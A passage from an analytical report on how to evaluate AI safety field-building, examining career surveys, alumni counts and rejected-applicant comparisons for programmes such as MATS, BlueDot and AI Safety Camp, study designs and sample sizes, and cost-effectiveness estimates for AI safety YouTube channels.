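In the surveys, people whose careers changed assign the credit, and they usually have less at stake than the organisations they credit. In that respect the surveys improve on the Oxfam Novib harvest, where partner organisations described their own contributions. But nobody independent checks respondents' accounts, as substantiation would require. In 2020 the researchers compared respondents' ratings of student and local groups with their written life stories, and adjusted the rating in eight of 155 cases.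 This comparison can catch a careless answer, but a mistaken memory would affect both the rating and the story.

An evaluator could draw a random sample of 30 respondents who say a group changed their career plans, and look for evidence of those plans from before they joined. Someone who says that a student group turned her away from a career in finance may have old job applications, or a former flatmate who remembers her plans. These checks would offer some protection against people's tendency to remember their careers as more orderly than they were.

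### What 25% can mean

Even if every respondent remembered perfectly, the survey could not show how often the same influences failed to bring people into the field. Rose acknowledged that it was "primarily data about success stories" and captured very little about people who started towards the field and then left, or who never started.

Consider 1,000 students with similar grades and subjects, 400 of whom join a university AI safety group. Forty of the 1,000 later enter the field, and ten of those name the group as a top influence. A survey of the 40 would find that 25% named a university group, the same share as in 2023. This is compatible with very different effects:

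| Effect of the group | Entrants among 400 members | Entrants among 600 others | Change due to the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16 (4%) | 24 (4%) | 0 |
| Helpful | 28 (7%) | 12 (2%) | 20 more entrants |
| Harmful | 10 (2.5%) | 30 (5%) | 10 fewer entrants |

The last column assumes that, without the group, members would have entered the field at the same rate as the others. In the first case, the ten people may be sincere in crediting the group, since they first met the subject there, but they would have come across it elsewhere. In the second, the survey understates the group's effect, because the group brought in 20 people and only ten named it. In the third, the group put off more students than it recruited, yet a quarter of the field would still credit such groups in the survey.

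Knowing the rates for members and non-members would rule out some of these cases, but it wouldn't show how much effect the group had, because members choose to join. Suppose 125 of the 1,000 students already care a lot about AI risk and have a 25% chance of entering the field, while the other 875 have a 1% chance. If 100 of the keen students and 300 of the others join the group, about 28 members and 12 non-members will enter the field. These numbers match the second row, even though the group has no effect in this example.

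The same problem affects comparisons between groups. In 2020 the groups at Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford and Harvard received between 40% and 55% of the credit respondents gave to EA groups. Rose suggested there might be room for much more impact at universities such as Princeton and MIT, while noting that some groups were much younger than others. But the four leading groups may have had more members, or members who were already more likely to choose such careers. Some respondents had founded or run the groups they credited, so they were probably keener than the average member to begin with.

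A funder could get closer to an answer by looking at when groups started. If students at a university began entering the field at a higher rate soon after a group opened, and students at similar universities without a group didn't, the group would be a likely cause. When Coefficient Giving can't support every promising group at once, it could also choose by lottery which ones to fund first, so that universities with keener students wouldn't tend to get groups sooner.

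### Nine career stories

Bergal couldn't publish the survey's written answers, so she asked nine people how they came to their work and what had influenced them most. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, summarised most of the stories, and she lightly edited the summaries. She says she cherry-picked the people to some extent. At least six of the nine work or have worked for Coefficient Giving or organisations it has funded.

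The stories are still useful because they contain details that a percentage leaves out. Neel Nanda, a researcher at Google DeepMind, recalls that he was "pretty sure" he would go into finance. A call with 80,000 Hours made him less perfectionist about trying AI safety and put him in touch with people in the field. He later came close to accepting a full-time offer from the trading firm Jane Street. A job offer is much better evidence of what someone would otherwise have done than their feeling that a programme was important. But Nanda's offer doesn't show that the call was decisive, because he had also been reading about these ideas since he was 14, had attended a summer programme and had belonged to Cambridge's EA group.

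Marius Hobbhahn makes the strongest claim, that Apollo Research, the AI safety organisation he founded, "definitely wouldn't exist without MATS". He says he developed his research plan and met early members of the team there. An evaluator could check this account with his mentor and first colleagues. But he also credits personal grants, people who encouraged him and the funders who provided Apollo's starting capital. Each may have been necessary, so giving each full credit and adding up the results would count Apollo more than once.

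Other people say they got into the field sooner because of an influence. Catherine Brewer, who works on AI governance at Coefficient Giving, thinks friends in Oxford sped her up by perhaps six months, though this then led her to a summer fellowship. Her colleague Julian Hazell, whom Bergal quotes separately, says he would probably have entered AI governance anyway, but that a grant and a fellowship made him useful much faster. In the survey's main question, an influence that created a career counts the same as one that brought it forward by six months.

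### Recruiting people or doing the work

Bergal's case for field-building begins with what she calls the multiplier effect. Someone who can quickly persuade an equally talented friend to work in the field for life will probably achieve more by doing so than by spending that time on research. The argument depends on how valuable that person's own research would have been and on how easy it is to change what talented people do, and the surveys provide evidence only about the second.

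The size of the multiplier depends heavily on what recruits would have done otherwise. Suppose a researcher gives up a year of work to recruit others. If she brings in one equally able person who would never have joined otherwise and who stays for 30 years, the field gains 30 years of research for the one she gave up. If that person would have joined six months later anyway, the field gains only half a year, and she would need two such recruits to break even. If AI safety work will matter only for the next five years, the first kind of recruit adds five years and the second still adds half a year, so the ratio between them falls from 60 to 10.

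Bergal nonetheless believes that many of the latest hires at organisations such as Redwood Research, METR and Anthropic's safety teams could start or help start field-building organisations, and would have more impact if they did. She says she has no "rigorous method" for comparing the two kinds of work and offers her intuitions instead. She also notes that good research attracts people to a field, so direct work accounts for some of the multiplier.

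To show that others agree, Bergal quotes four people who favour more field-building but don't mainly work on it. Two are her colleagues at Coefficient Giving, and two work at Redwood, which Coefficient Giving has supported. Buck Shlegeris, Redwood's chief executive, was more cautious about her claim on new hires. He didn't know how many of them could found such organisations, but thought that any who could should strongly consider it. The four come from a small circle with shared views and funding, so their endorsements provide little more evidence than one or two independent ones would.

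### Influence and impact

Even a perfect record of who influenced whom would not show whether the influence did any good. In a comment on *EA Meta Funding Landscape Report*, a former donor to 80,000 Hours accepted that the charity had had a tremendous influence on EA, but wrote that "influence is not impact". The donor's household had been among the charity's largest supporters from 2014 to 2018.

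Rose and Zabel had tried to deal with this by weighting each 2020 respondent by the expected value of their career, so a respondent with a weight of 100 counted as much as two with a weight of 50. Advisers supplied the weights, but not independently. One adviser first gave a weight to all 217 people, often without knowing them, and the others then entered their own figures where they disagreed. Advisers could also defer to one another, so the averages probably hide some disagreement. Rose stressed how uncertain the weights were.

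OpenAI scored far higher with the weights than without them, because its employees tended to have high weights and to credit their employer with increasing their impact. The advisers' belief that these were valuable careers therefore became evidence that OpenAI was a valuable influence. Someone who thinks OpenAI has made AI more dangerous would count the same influence as harmful.

### Harm, and the replies on LessWrong

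Bergal writes that field-building can do harm by misrepresenting important ideas to a wide audience, alienating people who would have been sympathetic, or giving power to people who make the field worse. She cites Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of FTX, as a substantial negative in the record of groups concerned with catastrophic risk. Her best guess is that the overall effect has still been very positive, but she doesn't explain her reasoning in detail.

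The surveys can provide little support for that guess. In 2020 respondents could say that an influence had hindered them, and they did so more often for organisations and writing associated with the rationalist community, a movement concerned with clear thinking that overlaps with EA. Negative ratings still made up less than 10% of the total for all but a few of the 34 influences. However, anyone a programme had driven away entirely would not have been invited. 80,000 Hours recognises that such people are hard to survey, but thinks one bad impression rarely makes someone give up on AI safety. A programme could test this by contacting people who dropped out after one session.

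Commenters on *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* at LessWrong, a forum where much of the AI safety community discusses its work, raised a more serious objection. One argued that the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic was, loosely speaking, a result of earlier efforts to build a field around existential risk. The commenter thought field-building has probably done much more harm than good so far if those companies count as its results, but wasn't sure they should.

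In the main reply, Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, argued that anyone who counts harms this broadly must count benefits just as broadly. Those benefits include a long public record of concern about AI, which people now use to work out what to do. Bergal agreed, and added that a world without the movement would face the same dangers with less understanding of them. She also expects new programmes to speed up AI much less than early ones may have, because so much other money and talent has since entered the industry.

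This is a fair answer to selective accounting, but it doesn't show which total is larger. That depends on how much sooner powerful AI will arrive because of these companies and how much better prepared the world is because of the movement, neither of which a career survey could measure. Bergal's point about new programmes is stronger, because a funder deciding on next year's grants needs to know their future effects.

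Another commenter worried that training programmes feed people into work that makes AI more capable. Someone replied with a hypothetical in which there are 10,000 capabilities researchers and 1,000 safety researchers, and a programme adds 500 people to each side. The ratio falls from 10 to 1 to 7 to 1, but this is progress only if the ratio is what matters. If the 500 extra capabilities researchers bring dangerous systems closer, the world may still be worse off. A commenter from MATS reported that its alumni in safety jobs outnumber those in capabilities jobs by eight to one. That is more reassuring, but a simple count gives the founder of a major AI company the same weight as any other employee.

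Habryka's own main concern was that some field-building work is predictably very good and some is predictably very bad. Roughly, he distrusts programmes that send people to places where they have incentives to build more powerful AI or gain power for themselves, and favours those that put people in a position to help others understand the situation. He said he was willing to register predictions about these kinds of programme. A funder could take up this offer by asking him and Bergal to rate the same 20 programmes, then checking three years later where the participants work and what they have done.

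Two further objections concern who should join AI safety. One commenter guessed that perhaps half of the people who start in the field over the next year will never catch up with AI systems in research ability. Others replied that most of the field's impact doesn't come from research, and Bergal said that even some university students had become useful within a year. The survey can't settle this because most of its respondents joined when AI systems were far weaker. Another commenter had met dozens of people with experience in areas such as public health who seemed to feel pressure to switch to AI. The survey would count such a switch as a success without subtracting the work the person gave up.

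### Which of the four methods appear

Neither Bergal's post, Rose's introduction to the 2020 survey nor Coefficient Giving's 2025 list of successes names any of the four foundation methods as its approach. Parts of contribution analysis, outcome harvesting and expert panels are there in substance, but the only results reported against the theory of change came without milestones set in advance:

| Method | What Coefficient Giving did | What is missing |
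|---|---|---|
| Contribution analysis | Asked people in 2020 whether something else could have had the same effect on them | A search for evidence against each claimed contribution |
| Outcome harvesting | Started from people in the field and worked back to their influences | Independent substantiation |
| Theory-of-change milestones | Reported enrolments and alumni jobs after the event | Targets with dates, set before the grants |
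| Expert panel | Had advisers choose respondents and weight their careers | Independent scoring, and judges from outside the network |

The lack of milestones is the easiest problem to fix. The enrolment and alumni figures in the 2025 list would be far more informative if Coefficient Giving had also published what it expected when it made the grants.

Coefficient Giving may have done better work in private. Rose mentions a non-public version of the 2020 report with fuller results, and describes the survey as one of many types of evidence behind the team's grants. The team may also set targets in unpublished grant agreements. These documents also don't show how other funders work. Longview Philanthropy, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropy founded by Eric and Wendy Schmidt, make their own judgments and may use any of the four methods, publicly or in private.

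### The five checks

The surveys do best on rival explanations, because of the open question, and worst on the denominator:

| Check | 2020 survey | 2023 survey |
|---|---|---|
| Standard fixed in advance | No, the published account sets no level of influence that would count as failure | No, Bergal gives no threshold for the 60% |
| Disinterested evidence | Weakly: the funder ran it and could identify respondents | Weakly: grantees also helped to supply respondents |
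| Denominator counted | No, advisers invited people with promising careers | No, it covered people in the field or likely to enter it |
| Rival explanations tested | Partly: families, books and character competed with programmes, but there was no comparison group | Partly, for the same reason |
| Bad verdict able to change funding | Partly: the results informed grants, but could hardly count against field-building as a whole | Unclear |

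On the last check, the 2020 survey did change the team's view of how much efforts differ in influence. The team had thought it plausible that a few efforts were more than 100 times as influential as the rest, but on the main rating scale the best scored only about 40 times as high as the worst. A funder can use a finding like that to move money from one programme to another. It is much harder to see what answers from successful people would have persuaded the team to spend less on field-building altogether. The team might have done so if respondents had rarely mentioned funded programmes, but AI safety was so small in 2020 that most newcomers had probably passed through one of those programmes, whether or not it changed their plans.

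### Surveying the lab

In the invented example, the foundation could ask the professor and the five researchers at the new lab the same open question. The university's careers office should send it as part of a general survey, so that they don't know the foundation is interested in workshops. After listing four influences, each person would say what she would probably be doing now without each influence, and whether she had other job offers or plans at the time.

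Suppose two of the six name a workshop. The organiser could report that a third of the lab's staff credit the workshops with shaping their careers, a higher share than university groups achieved in 2023. But only three of the 180 participants, fewer than 2%, work at the lab. If one of the two had already accepted a place on a PhD programme in AI safety before the workshop, her answer would be little evidence that it changed her career. The other might have turned down a job at a bank a month after the workshop, which would be worth following up. Neither could tell the foundation how many of the other participants entered the field, or how many similar people did so without attending.

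## Training programmes: alumni counts and comparison with rejected applicants

Training programmes have a list of everyone who applied, which Coefficient Giving's career surveys lacked. Many rejected applicants care about AI safety as much as the participants do, and some are nearly as able. Evaluators can therefore use rejected applicants' later careers as some evidence of what participants would have done without the programme.

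Nobody seems to have published a comparison of AI safety programmes' alumni with rejected applicants. *Do AI safety talent programmes work* (Thomas-Walters, 2026) audited 17 programmes, including MATS, SPAR and BlueDot Impact. Thomas-Walters is a professional programme evaluator who is new to AI safety and has no stake in any of the 17. None of the programmes had published a follow-up of rejected applicants or any other comparison group, and none had chosen its outcome measures before a cohort began. Only two gave a response rate for the survey behind their claims. Most programmes rely on counts of where their alumni work, and some also ask alumni what difference the programme made.

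### Arb Research's assessment of AI Safety Camp

AI Safety Camp, founded in 2018, is the oldest of the 17. Small teams of newcomers work part-time and online on a research project for about three months. By early 2024 the organisers were running the ninth edition without funding and said they wouldn't run a tenth unless they found some. They had also commissioned Arb Research, a consultancy, to assess the camp's impact.

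Arb surveyed the camp's former participants and looked at what they had gone on to do. It estimated that 5–10% had become AI safety researchers who would not otherwise have joined the field, at a cost of about $12,000 to $30,000 per researcher. To judge what people would have done otherwise, it relied partly on whether their involvement in AI safety rose sharply after the camp.

This excludes people who were already established in the field, but not those who were about to enter it. A student might read about AI risk in January, join the camp in March and win a research grant in December. Her involvement would rise sharply even if she would have applied for the grant without the camp. Arb acknowledged that such people "may not have needed AISC to break into AIS research in the first place".

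The cost estimate is sensitive to how common such people are. If a third of the researchers Arb credited to the camp would have joined anyway, the cost per additional researcher rises to between $18,000 and $45,000. If two-thirds would have, it rises to between $36,000 and $90,000. A survey of participants can't show which of these is closest to the truth.

Critics also objected that the organisers had paid for the assessment. The organisers replied that they had asked for an honest evaluation, partly to test their own beliefs, and were unlikely to hire Arb again. Arb had put an evaluator with no connection to the camp in charge, though a colleague who worked with him had taken part in early editions. One critic responded that people rarely criticise a paying client harshly in public, even after a one-off job, because they expect to deal with that client or similar ones later. One organiser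 agreed that this was a general problem. This is a good reason to discount the more favourable end of Arb's range, but Arb did publish the main weakness in its own estimate.

Another objection was that Arb should have valued the research instead of counting researchers, since a few people probably produce most of it. Funding for the camp's projects is similarly concentrated: AI Safety Camp's appeal for its eleventh edition lists about $1.4 million in later grants to projects that began there, and two projects received roughly 65% of it. The organisers had asked Arb to interview the most successful alumni for a second report. Those interviews could show what the alumni believe they owe to the camp, but not how many equally successful people started elsewhere.

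The objection most relevant to a funder was that the camp had changed. An evaluator for the Long-Term Future Fund, which had supported earlier editions, thought project leaders had become markedly weaker since 2021. He therefore gave little weight to the record of past camps and recommended against a grant. Even if Arb's estimate was accurate for those camps, it could have been a poor forecast for the next one.

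AI Safety Camp kept running. Its tenth edition raised about $60,000, according to a commenter on Manifund. Applied Cognitive Oversight Tracker's *AI Safety Camp 11 (AISC11)* lists an eleventh edition with 27 projects from January to April 2026. For the twelfth, the camp sought $126,000 to cover its basic costs, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund agreed to match donations until the end of March 2026.

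Arb's findings probably had little to do with this. One potential donor was reluctant because the camp hosts some projects that campaign to stop or pause AI, and a commenter on *Why AI Safety Camp struggles with fundraising (FBB #2)* blamed the camp's leadership. An estimate of the cost per researcher doesn't address either concern.

### What MATS and BlueDot count

MATS and BlueDot have far more money than AI Safety Camp, but their published figures don't provide a better estimate of what their programmes add:

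| Claim | Who is counted | Who reports it | Rejected applicants followed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS: about 80% of alumni work in AI safety | People who took part before 2025 | MATS | No |
| MATS: 83–100% of each cohort at AI safety organisations | Alumni who chose to answer a 2025 survey | MATS | No |
| BlueDot: 25% of graduates land "impactful roles" within six months | Not stated | BlueDot | No |
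| BlueDot: "hundreds" of graduates at Anthropic, DeepMind and the UK's AI Security Institute | Graduates since 2021 | BlueDot | No |

MATS has trained 446 fellows and says that about 10% have co-founded AI safety startups. Ryan Kidd of MATS says that 80% of alumni from before 2025 work in AI safety. Leaving out recent fellows is sensible because they have had little time to find a job. But 80% would be impressive only if similar people who didn't attend do much worse, and MATS chooses its fellows partly because they already look likely to succeed.

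MATS surveyed its alumni in the third quarter of 2025 and received 123 responses. It warns that successful alumni were more likely to respond and treats the results as an upper bound. Its write-up is also inconsistent. In the text, MATS puts the share working at AI safety organisations at 50–80% or more, well below the range in its table. It also says that respondents named connections and a stronger CV more often than skills, although "increased research/technical skill" tops the table with 32 mentions.

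For its 2024 alumni report, MATS asked alumni whether their publication would have happened without the programme, and 78% of respondents said it "possibly" or "probably" would not have. Combining the two answers makes the figure hard to interpret, since someone who saw a one-in-five chance that their work would have gone unpublished without MATS could honestly choose "possibly". 10% of alumni said that MATS had brought their publication forward by more than six months, and 14% said by one to six months.

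Thomas-Walters points out that in the same report, 30% of alumni said they would have attended without a stipend. She argues that people this motivated are the most likely to have entered the field anyway. That may be true, but they may also have been willing to attend unpaid because they expected MATS to help them a lot. Only 46% of alumni answered the survey, so the true share among all alumni is uncertain.

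BlueDot's figures are even harder to interpret. BlueDot Impact says it has trained over 7,000 people in AI safety, governance and biosecurity, and that hundreds of them work at three organisations it names. If "hundreds" means anything from 200 to 900, that is between 3% and 13%. This doesn't contradict BlueDot's 25% figure for impactful roles, which may include other employers or cover only some courses. But nobody can check that figure without a definition of an impactful role. An early version of the course did have a baseline, as its organisers estimated that only 18 of the 342 people they accepted were already working on AI safety.

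Jamie Bernardi, who ran BlueDot's AI safety course, wrote in 2024 that people take the course because they are already interested in the subject, so its organisers will never know which of the participants' later steps it caused. This is a good argument against judging the course by its participants alone, but organisers could compare them with rejected applicants, who were also interested.

### Comparing people on either side of the cut-off

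A programme's effect is better estimated by comparing accepted and rejected applicants near the cut-off, where chance, such as which reviewer read the application, might have reversed the decision. Comparing everyone accepted with everyone rejected is simpler but would be badly biased, because a programme that selects well would look effective even if it taught nothing.

In a regression discontinuity design, an evaluator would plot the share of applicants who work in AI safety 18 months later against their scores. The share will probably rise gradually with the score, since stronger applicants have better prospects with or without the programme. If it also jumps at the cut-off, the programme is a likely cause, because ability shouldn't change abruptly there. Suppose 40% of applicants just below the cut-off enter the field and 57% of those just above it do. If the gradual trend accounts for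 two points of the 17-point difference, the programme's estimated effect is 15 points.

Thomas-Walters cites a 2018 study by Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt that used this method on grants to young scientists. It found that applicants just above the funding line won more than twice as much research money over the next eight years as those just below it.

The method works best if admissions scores are only a rough guide to ability, and data from MATS (2026) suggest that they are. Across three cohorts, information from applications explained between 8% and 34% of the variation in mentors' later ratings of fellows. A coding test that helped to predict who got in did not predict those ratings at all. Part of this weakness arises because mentors rated only the people MATS had accepted, and scores predict less within a group of strong candidates than they would across all applicants.

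For its summer 2026 programme, MATS had about 2,200 applicants, made around 120 offers and put 63 people on a waiting list. Despite these numbers, the programme would be harder to study than Thomas-Walters suggests when she says that programmes already hold the necessary scores. MATS used a single score to choose about 600 finalists, but the lowest-scoring finalists almost never received an offer, so narrowly passing the cutoff hardly changed an applicant's chance of a place. Mentors made the final decisions by each ranking their own applicants. An evaluator would have to compare the last person each mentor accepted with the first one on the waiting list, then combine the results across mentors.

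The evaluator should also define the outcome and publish the analysis plan before seeing any results. Otherwise a programme could run the comparison privately and release it only if the results are favourable. Whoever looks up the applicants' current jobs shouldn't know which of them were accepted. Applicants provided their data to apply for a place, so the programme may need their consent to use it for research.

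### Drawing lots among near-equal applicants

A lottery makes the comparison more reliable because only chance separates winners from losers. The programme first accepts the applicants it is sure about and rejects those who are clearly unsuitable, then draws lots for the remaining places among people it can't confidently rank. On average, winners and losers will be equally able, motivated and well connected, so if they later differ by more than chance would explain, the difference is probably due to the programme.

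The main objection is that a lottery is unfair to a strong applicant who loses. This objection is weaker if the programme's ranking of applicants near the cut-off is mostly noise. A programme can reduce the unfairness by explaining the rules before people apply. One commenter on Thomas-Walters's audit also proposed giving a certificate to applicants who met the bar but lost the lottery.

Kidd objected to randomising places because MATS's mentors are volunteers who want to work only with the best applicants, and MATS can't force anyone on them. He also believes that the world may have only a few years before AI matches human abilities, so a slightly weaker cohort could do lasting harm. These are strong objections to randomising every place, but much weaker ones to drawing lots between two applicants when a mentor would be happy with either. They don't apply to studying past decisions.

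None of the 17 programmes has published a study of either kind. The closest example that Thomas-Walters found in the effective altruism movement is a 2024 study by Fodor and Tidmarsh, which compared changes among people who attended a conference with changes among people who didn't, but did not use the conference's admissions decisions. ML4Good, which runs AI safety training camps and was not in the audit, responded to it by publishing an impact assessment and said it would aim to follow up rejected applicants from its next cohort. Unpublished studies may exist. According to Kidd, Coefficient Giving has investigated MATS's impact in detail several times but has not shared the results.

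### How many people a comparison needs

Suppose that 40% of near-equal applicants would enter the field without a programme and 55% would with it. A study should meet the usual standard of 80% power at the 5% significance level, so that it would detect this 15-point rise four times out of five and would wrongly report an effect one time in 20 if the programme made no difference.

For two equal groups, the number of people needed in each is approximately

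n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the shares entering the field without and with the programme. The values 1.96 and 0.84 come from the 5% level and 80% power. With p₁ = 0.40 and p₂ = 0.55, this gives 7.84 × 0.4875 / 0.0225, or about 170 people in each group. The number grows quickly as the effect gets smaller:

| Share entering without the programme | Share entering with it | People needed in each group |
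|---|---|---|
| 40% | 60% | 94 |
| 40% | 55% | 170 |
| 40% | 50% | 384 |
| 40% | 45% | 1,529 |

These figures are for a lottery. A cut-off study needs more people because it has to separate the jump at the cut-off from the gradual effect of the score. If scores follow a bell curve and the cut-off is in the middle, it needs about 2.75 times as many people, or roughly 470 in each group to detect a 15-point rise.

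### Small cohorts

Few programmes are large enough to do this alone. ARENA, a technical training course, takes about 30 people at a time, and LASR Labs, a research programme, takes 12 to 16. Even if MATS drew lots for 40 of its 120 places among 80 near-equal applicants, it would need five rounds to reach 170 people in each group. At three rounds a year, the draws and the 18 months of follow-up would take about three years.

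Studying past cohorts gives a faster answer. MATS already has data on several, and its *Cross-cohort validation & discovery (7.0–10.0)* shows that the applicant pool grew from 878 to 2,210 over four cohorts. Programmes could also pool their results, as Thomas-Walters recommends. A pooled study could show whether such programmes work on average, though a useless programme might go unnoticed among several good ones.

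A funder could still learn something from a smaller study that reported its uncertainty. With 60 people in each group, a finding of 55% against 40% would have a 95% confidence interval from about −3 to +33 percentage points. That would make a harmful effect of ten points unlikely, though it wouldn't establish that the programme works. Someone might wrongly read "no significant effect" as proof that the programme failed.

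Near-equal applicants may be the wrong people to study, however large the sample. A commenter who selects participants for ML4Good estimated that the best three people in a cohort of 15 often matter more than the other 12 together, and they are seldom close to the cut-off. Thomas-Walters answered that outstanding applicants are also the most likely to succeed without help. Both could be right, but neither design can test this, because a programme would have to reject some of its best applicants. Results at the cut-off are more useful for deciding whether to expand a programme from, say, 60 places to 70 than for deciding whether it should exist.

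### When rejected applicants go elsewhere

People rejected by one programme often attend another or apply again. Chris Clay examined more than 600 profiles from nine fellowships and found that 21.5% of the people had done at least one other fellowship. MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers* reports that 569 of about 2,200 applicants said they had applied to MATS before.

Any effect looks smaller when rejected applicants attend other programmes. If 30% of the rejected group attend an equally good programme, 44.5% of that group will enter the field instead of 40%. The difference between the groups shrinks from 15 points to 10.5, and the study needs about 350 people in each group to detect it.

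The smaller difference is still the right one for some decisions, such as whether to close a single programme, because closing it would harm the field less if rejected applicants can easily get the same training elsewhere. But a funder deciding whether to support fellowships at all needs to know the effect of attending any of them. The evaluator should therefore record which other programmes both groups attended and report how many people in each group attended none. She shouldn't drop the rejected applicants who went elsewhere, because they are probably keener than those who didn't.

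The result also depends on when the evaluator follows up. Kidd says MATS's main goal is to get talented people into safety careers as fast as possible, so he doesn't expect every placement to be counterfactual. A programme that only speeds people up should produce a large difference between alumni and rejected applicants after six months, and little or none after three years. An evaluator could estimate how much time the programme saved alumni by looking up both groups at several dates.

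### A job is a weak measure of useful work

Even a study that assigns places by lottery can overstate a programme's benefit to the field if it measures success by whether applicants get jobs in AI safety. Suppose 20 applicants of nearly equal ability want ten jobs. A programme trains ten of them, chosen at random, and employers then hire seven of the trained applicants and three of the others. The success rates would be 70% and 30%, but all ten jobs would have been filled without the programme. The programme would have helped the field only if the people hired did better work than those who would otherwise have got the jobs, or if it saved employers time in finding them.

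This is a serious problem if the field has more trained juniors than jobs. Weronika Żurek, whose review of the talent shortage Thomas-Walters cites, estimates that 2,000 to 2,500 fellows will finish research programmes in 2026. She thinks the field is short of senior mentors, experienced managers and grantmakers. Thomas-Walters suggests asking employers, when they hire, who else they considered and what they would have done if the successful candidate had not applied. Funders would learn more from a few such answers than from another placement rate.

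People also disagree about which jobs are good for safety. AI Safety Camp considers jobs at OpenAI net negative and is seriously concerned about jobs at similar companies, while MATS recruits mentors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. One programme may therefore count a hire as a success that another would count as a failure. Evaluators can at least list employers and roles separately, so that readers can judge for themselves.

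To measure research quality, evaluators could ask experts to score work by accepted and rejected applicants without knowing who wrote it. This would cost more than looking up applicants' jobs, and evaluators would still have to count people who have left research and have nothing to submit.

### The five checks

Arb's assessment is more open about its limits than most of the alumni figures, but it can't rule out the main rival explanation:

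| Check | AI Safety Camp assessment | How to do better |
|---|---|---|
| Standard fixed in advance | No, the camp set no target before its cohorts began | Publish the outcome and a threshold before applications open |
| Disinterested evidence | Partly: an outsider led it, but the organisers paid and alumni supplied much of the evidence | Have a funder hire the evaluator |
| Denominator counted | Partly: it estimated a share of all participants but left out rejected applicants | Follow applicants from both groups |
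| Rival explanations tested | Weakly: it admitted that participants were already interested but had no comparison group | Compare people near the cut-off or draw lots |
| Bad verdict able to change funding | Partly: the camp urgently needed donors, but some had objections that the assessment didn't address | Ask funders beforehand which findings would change their minds |

Kidd suggested that AI Safety Camp commissioned an outside analysis because its fundraising had gone badly, and that better-funded organisations had little incentive to commission one. If that is right, the programmes with enough applicants for a good study have the least reason to run one, so their funders will have to ask for it.

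### Drawing lots for the next workshops

In the invented example, the foundation has three months to decide on the second grant, enough time to look up the people the organiser turned away from the first six workshops. Suppose the organiser has records of 60 who narrowly missed a place. If six of them (10%) now do AI safety work, compared with 20 of the 180 participants (11%), the workshops may have added very little. But with so few people to compare, the workshops could still plausibly have raised the share doing this work by up to about ten percentage points.

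The foundation can get a much better answer from the next series by making a lottery a condition of the grant. The organiser would give 30 of the 180 places to the people she most wants and fill the other 150 by lottery from 300 suitable applicants, which leaves 150 winners and 150 losers to compare. The foundation guessed that 5% would start AI safety work without a workshop and set a target of 15%. Detecting that difference takes about 137 people in each group, so 150 would be enough even if a few can't be traced later. The lottery would also replace the weakest part of the earlier milestone, the guess about how many would have started anyway, with a measured rate. A major AI incident in 2027 would affect winners and losers alike, so it shouldn't bias the comparison.

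## Cost-effectiveness estimates for AI safety videos and student programmes

A training programme can trace its applicants, but a YouTube channel may have millions of anonymous viewers. The channel's funders usually know how many people watched but very little about what they did next. Some evaluators therefore use a cost-effectiveness model, multiplying the quantities they can count by estimates of the ones they can't, then dividing by the cost.

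In *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*, Marcus Abramovitch and Austin Chen (2025) estimated the cost-effectiveness of about ten channels and podcasts. They wanted to do for AI safety what GiveWell, a charity evaluator that publishes its calculations, does for global health. Both had a stake in the subject, since Chen works at Manifund, which funds such videos, and Abramovitch recommends grants there.

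### From views to adjusted minutes per dollar

Their unit is the quality-adjusted viewer minute, and the calculation has five steps:

1. Multiply each video's views by its length and by the average share watched. Abramovitch assumed a share of 33% unless creators sent him their own data.
2. Multiply by the quality of the audience. A random person anywhere in the world counts as 1, and most audiences should score between 1 and 10.
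3. Multiply by the fidelity of the message, meaning how well the video conveys its point and how important that point is. The average video by Robert Miles, who has explained AI safety on YouTube for about ten years, counts as 1. If two minutes of another video are worth one of his, that video scores 0.5.
4. Multiply by the alignment of the message with the evaluator's own values, from −1 for the opposite of what she wants viewers to hear to 1 for exactly what she wants.
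5. Divide by the cost. This includes unpaid work at market rates, less any income from advertising and sponsors.

Abramovitch's script estimated that people had watched 31.6 million minutes of Miles's videos. He had found about $300,000 in grants to Miles over three years, so he assumed a cost of $100,000 a year for ten years, or $1 million. That gives 31.6 minutes per dollar. He gave Miles's audience a weight of 12 and the other two weights were 1, so the result is about 379 adjusted minutes per dollar.

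Abramovitch and Chen reported that good channels produce roughly 150 to 300 adjusted minutes per dollar. They calculated that a dollar would pay someone on the average world income to watch for ten minutes, or buy about eight minutes of YouTube advertising, but these two figures are unadjusted. Without the adjustment, Miles's channel is only about three times as good as paying people to watch, rather than 38 times.

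AI Species and Cognitive Revolution, which both earn money from their content, were among the best performers. Rational Animations, which makes animated explainers and had spent $4.4 million, came eighth with or without the weights. One commenter re-ranked the channels by views per dollar and then by two averages of views and minutes. His figures also imply how each channel did on minutes alone:

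| Channel | Views per dollar | Minutes per dollar, relative to the average |
|---|---|---|
| AI in Context | 36 | 2.5 |
| AI Species | 35 | 2.4 |
| Cognitive Revolution | 23 | 1.7 |
| Future of Life Institute podcast | 35 | 1.2 |
| The AI Risk Network | 8 | 1.0 |
| The Inside View | 7 | 0.4 |
| Robert Miles | 7 | 0.2 |
| Rational Animations | 5 | 0.2 |
| Doom Debates | 1 | 0.1 |
| Michael Trazzi's TikTok clips | 217 | 0.1 |

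The TikTok clips rank first by a wide margin on views but at or near the bottom on minutes. Which measure is better depends on how much a viewer's hundredth minute is worth compared with her first, and nobody has measured that. When a commenter asked, Abramovitch wasn't sure whether he would prefer 4 million people watching for an hour or 100 million watching for two minutes, though the first option has 20% more total minutes. He was fairly sure he would prefer the hour-long option only if 5 to 6 million people watched, which would give it 50% to 80% more minutes. He therefore seems to value long videos somewhat less per minute than his formula implies.

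### What the creators said

Miles replied with his own data. His channel's actual watch time was 46.4 million minutes. He had also presented many popular videos for Computerphile, a computer science channel, which the script had missed. These added an estimated 97.3 million minutes. He thought his total funding had been only about $300,000, although he had relied on an AI research tool for that figure. Chen answered that the $1 million was meant to include the income Miles had given up. With the audience weight kept at 12, the possible results are far apart:

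| Minutes counted | Cost | Adjusted minutes per dollar |
|---|---|---|
| 31.6M, the script's estimate | $1M | 379 |
| 46.4M, Miles's own channel | $1M | 557 |
| 143.7M, including Computerphile | $1M | 1,724 |
| 143.7M, including Computerphile | $300,000 | 5,747 |

The last figure is probably too high, since it leaves out Miles's unpaid time and Computerphile's production costs. Still, the estimates differ by up to a factor of fifteen even if we accept all the quality weights.

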